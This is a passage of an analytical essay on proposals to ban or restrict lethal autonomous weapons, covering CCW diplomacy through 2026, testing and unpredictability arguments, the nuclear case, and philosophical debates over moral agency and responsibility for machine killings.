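Wallach's later view weakens point 10, which requires a state that wants an exception to ensure that its weapon will be controllable. He now thought this appeared impossible, most obviously for systems that learn. If states applied this view strictly, they could grant few exceptions beyond fairly simple missile defences. Wallach had also lost some faith in the ban, writing that there was "little confidence" it would work because compliance and verification were so difficult. He called instead for standards and global governance to limit the weapons.

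### Exceptions or two tiers

Most states that want new rules now favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The ICRC (2026) supports this approach in an advocacy paper and says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. In an August 2026 working paper, it asked states to add two provisions to the GGE's draft. One would prohibit, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The other would limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

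The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The weapon might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

This proposal and Wallach's plan overlap less than one might expect:

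| Target of the autonomous weapon | Wallach | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Exempt from the ban | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Unmanned submarine | Possible exception | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Tank with a crew | A person must approve each attack | Allowed, with restrictions |
| Civilian bus carrying soldiers | A person must approve each attack | Prohibited |
| Fighters attacking refugees | Probable exception | Prohibited |

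Wallach is stricter about the tank because he objects to a machine deciding to kill the crew, while the ICRC is less worried about a target that is very unlikely to be civilian. But the ICRC allows no exception for protecting refugees, and Wallach thought states would probably embrace one. The difference is greater still for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. A new weapon is lawful under the two-tier approach, subject to restrictions, unless it falls under a prohibition, whereas Wallach's plan makes it illegal until its sponsors win an exception. Point 4 would give them guidelines for borderline cases.

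Wallach does not say who would grant the exceptions. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any party could block them. Russia could veto an exception for a weapon that Ukraine needed, and Ukraine could do the same to Russia. States would foresee this and demand their exceptions before signing, so the ban would have large gaps from the start. If each state granted its own exceptions instead, the system would look much like the Pentagon's directive, under which officials review their own weapons.

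A vote among the parties after a technical review would work better. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments apply for exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, experts review the requests and the parties decide. Such a review would be harder for weapons than for pesticides, because a government that wanted to prove its weapon controllable would have to give away military secrets by showing rivals how it works.

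### Geneva, 2017 to 2026

The GGE began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. According to an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, the GGE confirmed in 2023 that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law".

That November the treaty's members gave the group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so both sides could accept the word. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had called the same year for binding rules by 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they renewed the appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines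 target humans.

Delegates spent much of the last session on human control. The draft they started from would have required "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the measures this would involve, including a responsible chain of command, limits on the time, area and number of attacks, the ability to deactivate the weapon, and a requirement that only a human could change the targets or the mission.

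Israel's delegate argued that the phrase suggested continuous human control, and supported changing it to "control and human judgment". The change matters because "human" would no longer modify "control". Britain's delegate also supported it, saying that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a state might need. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both "control" and "judgment".

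States adopted the report on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying them, and Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey had already stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. The report's requirement falls far short of Wallach's point 2.

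States at the same meeting disagreed widely about the next step. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. The United States called for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report weaker than the progress behind it, but sufficient to start negotiations.

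On 21 November the treaty's review conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

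Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the old campaign now calls itself, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, up from 42 a year earlier. Neither figure is comparable with the 19 states that supported a preemptive ban in 2016, because a binding instrument could permit most autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A state can support one without accepting anything like Wallach's ban. It is also too late for a ban to be fully preemptive. Panama's delegate told the GGE that armies were already using these weapons.

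### The landmine precedent

Wallach thought campaigners had some leverage because the CCW had failed before. In the 1990s its members could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in 1997. The treaty had 162 members by the time of the essay. Wallach argued that delegates knew a second failure on a popular cause might damage the CCW's whole approach to arms control. He added that this leverage would help only if the public truly supported a ban, states could distinguish lethal autonomous weapons from existing ones, and someone found a creative framework for an agreement.

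Governments do seem to worry about losing the forum. Russia's delegate called discussions elsewhere "counterproductive" in September 2026, and India and South Korea warned against splitting up the work. These worries may have helped produce the consensus report and the November decision. But a state that wants to save the CCW only has to agree to enough to keep the talks going. Fear of failure seems to have led to more talks for campaigners, but very little of the ban Wallach had in mind.

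The threat to leave the convention is also less convincing than in the 1990s. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, advised against moving the talks elsewhere. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol, but that would still be within the convention. Russia and the United States could not veto a separate treaty, but they probably would not join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty either, though Wallach notes that the Americans had pledged to follow most of it.

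The landmine treaty has since lost members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely. Autonomous drones are more useful to such countries than mines, so a ban on autonomous weapons that didn't include Russia would have trouble keeping them as members, if they joined at all.

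## The case that some autonomous weapons must be banned

Point 6 of Wallach's plan relies on the idea that a government that would never give up its autonomous drones might still agree that no machine should launch a nuclear missile. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives two arguments for prohibition, one moral and one based on unpredictability. The second is better suited to persuading such a government, because a diplomat who finds the moral argument vague can still accept that complex machines sometimes behave unexpectedly.

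### Why testing is never finished

Wallach told the delegates in 2016 that it was no longer enough to judge weapons by their reliability, which engineers had traditionally established through tests and experience in the field. Every part of an autonomous weapon can work properly while the weapon does something its operators did not expect. He therefore asked how predictable a weapon is, meaning how likely it is to behave as people anticipate and achieve what they intended when used for the tasks it was designed for. He said that only a law of physics is completely predictable and that everything else is predictable to some degree.

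His next premise is that autonomous weapons are "complex adaptive systems", which have many interacting parts and adjust to their surroundings. Such systems occasionally surprise the people who run them, and they can reach tipping points at which their behaviour changes fundamentally. Wallach described autonomous systems in general this way in his testimony, but in the essay he wrote "many if not most". He was right to qualify the claim, because the Phalanx gun follows fairly simple rules against a narrow range of targets, and navies have had decades to learn how it fails. The argument applies mainly to more flexible machines.

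Nobody can test such a machine in every situation it might meet. Suppose a drone's behaviour depends on ten conditions, such as the light, the weather and the number of people nearby, and each can take ten values. That makes ten billion combinations. Each software fix or new feature can change how the rest of the system behaves, so the testers have to start again, and Wallach thought no military could afford to keep retesting weapons that are constantly upgraded. Armies at war may not even finish the first round of tests. In 2013 Wallach pointed out that US Defense Secretary Robert Gates had authorised new drones for Iraq and Afghanistan before anyone had fully tested them, and those drones had very little autonomy.

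A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even worse, because it may change how it processes information. The weapon that attacks in June may differ from the one testers approved in March. Wallach considered it impossible to keep retesting such a weapon.

Engineers can sometimes avoid testing every case by using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program always has a certain property. Wallach thought that existing verification methods could not cope with machines that learn or plan in complicated human settings, though he allowed that better methods might come. One difficulty is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. A programmer can state exactly that a gun must not fire outside certain coordinates, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of a civilian.

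### Normal accidents and the Global Hawk

Complex systems can also fail even when nobody makes a mistake. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these failures "normal accidents". He expected them wherever the parts of a system interact in ways its designers did not foresee and depend on each other so closely that a problem spreads before anyone understands it. Wallach's standard example is the near meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

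High reliability theory is more optimistic. It grew out of studies of aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and others who do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Its supporters credit backup systems, constant training and a habit of reporting small errors early. Wallach suggests that planners assess a campaign under both theories, and warns that the two assessments may differ dramatically.

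The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Wallach cites, compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. In one incident during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway with flashing lights and stopped them.

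Wallach's own military example is less alarming. On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. It then accelerated, veered off the runway and ended up with its nose in the desert sand. The accident cost $5.3 million. Wallach writes that the operators misunderstood what the system was trying to do.

*Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the drone's test programme, traces the accident to pre-flight planning. One of the drone's equipment bays had a temperature problem, so the crew ordered an early return, which put the drone into a contingency mode. Heavy air traffic then forced it to use a secondary contingency plan. Nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan, and they made the drone speed up and turn right as it would after take-off. The commanded taxi speed was 155 knots (about 287 km/h), according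 to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*. Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that the Air Force's investigators blamed a software glitch.

If RAND is right, this accident is a much better example of the testing problem than of a normal accident. The error was in a part of the mission plan that the drone would reach only after two other things had gone wrong. It is a poor example of a normal accident because the test staff were working on five or more mission plans at a time, and the unit that helped them said afterwards that it had expected the planning to break down.

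After an accident like this, Wallach says, people usually blame the operators and propose giving the machine more autonomy. He thinks this makes matters worse, because the operators then have to anticipate what a more complicated machine will do. A cap on taxi speed would probably have prevented the Global Hawk accident. A drone that planned its own route to the hangar might have avoided it too, but the staff would then have had to check everything the planner might do. They had not managed to check a fixed list of commands.

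Soldiers are also slow to trust a machine whose behavior they cannot predict. Wallach cites Heather Roff and David Danks, who concluded that getting combatants to trust autonomous weapons that can plan or learn would take significant time, training and money. This does not rule the weapons out, but Wallach notes that planners seldom account for these requirements when they call autonomous systems cost-effective, and he doubts that armies would provide the training.

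### Probability times consequence

Everything so far applies to a robot with a machine gun as much as to one with a nuclear warhead. Wallach separates them with a standard formula, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose that each weapon attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 missions, and that such an error kills five people with the gun and 500,000 with the warhead. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected deaths per mission are:

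- machine gun: 1/10,000 × 5 = 0.0005
- nuclear warhead: 1/10,000 × 500,000 = 50

To make the warhead as safe as the gun, engineers would have to reduce its failure rate to one in a billion, and they could never confirm that rate by testing. To be 95 percent confident of it, they would need about three billion trials without a failure, each resembling a real war.

In 2023, Wallach applied the same formula to his example of a commander's drone, which has an 87 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance, unseen by the commander, of escalating the war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success would save 20 lives and escalation would kill 10,000 people. On average, the attack would save about 17 lives and take 100, so it would do far more harm than good even though it looks sensible to the commander. However, a piloted aircraft might also escalate a war, so only the extra chance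 of escalation counts against autonomy, and Wallach does not estimate it.

The argument is weaker for small armed drones. Wallach expected military strategists to accept the risks of these drones, particularly when comparing them with "often unreliable humans". He may have conceded slightly too much, because the formula gives the risk of one mission and armies fly small drones in enormous numbers. At the invented rate above, a million missions with the gun would kill 500 people by mistake. Thousands of drones may also run the same software, so one flaw could produce the same mistake in all of them before anyone notices. These risks are a good reason to restrict small drones and test them properly, but not enough for a ban, since soldiers flying a million missions would also kill people by mistake.

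The argument supports a ban on weapons that rewrite their own programming in use, whatever their payload, because no test result stays valid for them. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. But developers can train a system, stop its learning and then install the fixed version, which testers can examine like any other software. The fixed version may still behave strangely in an unfamiliar scene, and each update requires new tests. A ban on learning in the field would therefore not cover many weapons that use AI, and it would do little without a rule about retesting after updates.

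### The nuclear case

Wallach's strongest candidates for a ban are autonomous ballistic missiles and autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads. He writes that "no nation should want" such weapons, but a government might want them if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. Wallach himself explained in 2023 that American Trident submarines could fire from under the Arctic ice, which left Soviet leaders too little time to judge whether an attack was real and made an automated response more likely. The Soviet Union did build a partly automated retaliation system, called Perimeter, though by most accounts officers in a bunker had to take the last step.

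States have since moved towards Wallach's position on nuclear weapons, the easiest case on his list, but they have made only promises and signed no treaty. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Neither commitment is legally binding or comes with inspections. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control by a wide margin, but the United States and Russia voted against it. They may object less to the principle than to other countries having a say over their nuclear forces.

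A ban on autonomous launch would also cover only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president could order a launch without violating the ban.

It is also doubtful that the nuclear case helps the rest of Wallach's campaign much. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so it is an awkward place to negotiate about nuclear ones. And a state can promise to keep people in charge of its warheads while building as many autonomous drones as it likes. The two positions are consistent, because the drone looks fairly safe under the same formula that makes the warhead intolerable.

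### Evil in itself

Wallach needs his moral argument to justify a broader ban. Point 1 of the plan states the principle: "Only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans." He calls machines that select targets and initiate lethal force *mala in se* (evil in themselves), like rape or the use of biological weapons. He adds that people's sense of what is evil can change, as it has with slavery.

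Wallach argues that some autonomous weapons must be banned because machines lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to weigh civilian deaths against military gains, and because nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.

Engineers might one day give autonomous weapons at least some of the abilities they lack. If such a weapon is wrong only because it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, it is not evil in itself, since improving it could remove the objection. But better sensors would not make a machine responsible for its actions.

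Wallach's exceptions also fit badly with the label. His probable exception for protecting refugees would let machines choose which people to kill, but nobody suggests allowing rape or biological weapons for a good cause.

Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, which challenges the case for banning autonomous weapons because they lack certain abilities. A robot feels no fear or anger, he says, and can quickly take in information from many sensors. Its makers can also design it to risk destruction while it makes sure of a target. Wallach called this conjecture and wrote in 2013 that "warfare is not the place to test speculative possibilities". If robots ever become ethical actors who can answer for what they do, Wallach says, people can start to debate whether they are still machines. This does not really answer Arkin, whose robot would only have to kill fewer civilians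 than a soldier would, which it could do without being a moral agent.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a more careful defence of prohibition in 2016. He accepted that autonomous weapons might distinguish targets reliably in some settings, such as combat against submarines or aircraft, and that one can see the weapon as a tool of the officer who launches it. But Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people disrespects them in much the same way as mutilating their corpses. Armies may kill their enemies but may not mutilate the corpses, because mutilation expresses contempt for the enemy's humanity even though a corpse cannot suffer. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and he takes the widespread public revulsion at killer robots as evidence that convention treats their use as contemptuous.

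Sparrow's argument explains how a weapon could be morally wrong even if it made no mistakes, but it rests on public feeling, which may not last. Wallach admits that the consensus against the weapons comes partly from "speculative, futuristic, and fictional scenarios". People who have watched years of drone footage from Ukraine may feel differently, and the argument would then be much weaker.

### Does a machine decide?

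Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, rejects the whole approach. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics who object to machines making life-and-death decisions treat the machines too much like people. In his view, an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, the people who chose those rules decided to kill, not the weapon. He adds that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He thinks machines will eventually follow IHL better than real soldiers do.

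In a reply to Heller's article, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic deny that the critics make this mistake. Schwarz and Renic agree that machines do not decide as humans do, and say that this is the problem. Somebody who sets a weapon's targeting rules in advance cannot know exactly whom it will attack, and Schwarz and Renic doubt that setting the rules involves enough human judgment to count as a decision to kill a particular person. Heller had compared autonomous weapons with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what killing is and can take responsibility for it.

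Schwarz and Renic also question Heller's evidence. He had cited a company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, which, even if true, means about one error in every 19 attempts. Another figure, nearly 95 percent accuracy in spotting guns, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will outperform humans morally "an article of faith".

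Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts the warning about corporate claims but keeps his main argument. He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it follows IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and the state that wants to use it must show this. Weapons might meet that standard soon at sea but perhaps never in dense cities. If they never improve enough, he says, he will join the campaign against them. He asks what evidence would change his critics' minds, and why a killer's understanding of death should make war less violent.

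Heller has the stronger argument about missing abilities. They are a reason to keep a weapon out of use until someone shows that it performs well enough, which he already accepts. But his standard is hard to apply. Wallach warned that reliable benchmarks for accidents in combat would be difficult to collect, though he allowed that realistic simulations might show machines outperforming people. Following the law may also be too low a standard. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that even perfect compliance with the laws of war is compatible with wrongful killing on a massive scale. For example, an invading army could obey every rule of IHL while killing thousands of soldiers who were only defending their country. Heller grants that IHL authorises as much violence as it restrains, but he knows of no better way to restrain it.

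### Who answers for the killing

Wallach's argument from responsibility holds, though in a narrower form than he gave it. He is right that nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful sense, but that does not mean nobody is responsible, because people built the weapon and sent it out.

Sparrow argued in 2007 that these people might escape blame too. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict, and its commander did not order the crime. Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) with the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for the killings by children he armed, even though the children made some choices of their own. Likewise, they argue, those who deploy a robot not competent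 to fight are responsible for its wrongful killings.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame. Likewise, a robot built to a proper standard might occasionally kill a civilian without anyone being at fault. They would allow such a robot only if it exposed civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and if its makers had reduced that risk as far as was technically feasible. Governments would have a duty to set and enforce the standard.

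On this view, a commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is much like an adult who arms a child. The commander is responsible for the deaths and should never have released the weapon. This reasoning supports banning the same self-altering weapons that Wallach's argument from unpredictability excludes, but it gives no reason to ban an autonomous weapon that rarely makes mistakes and whose users understand its limits. Anyone who still objects to that weapon needs an argument like Sparrow's claim about respect.
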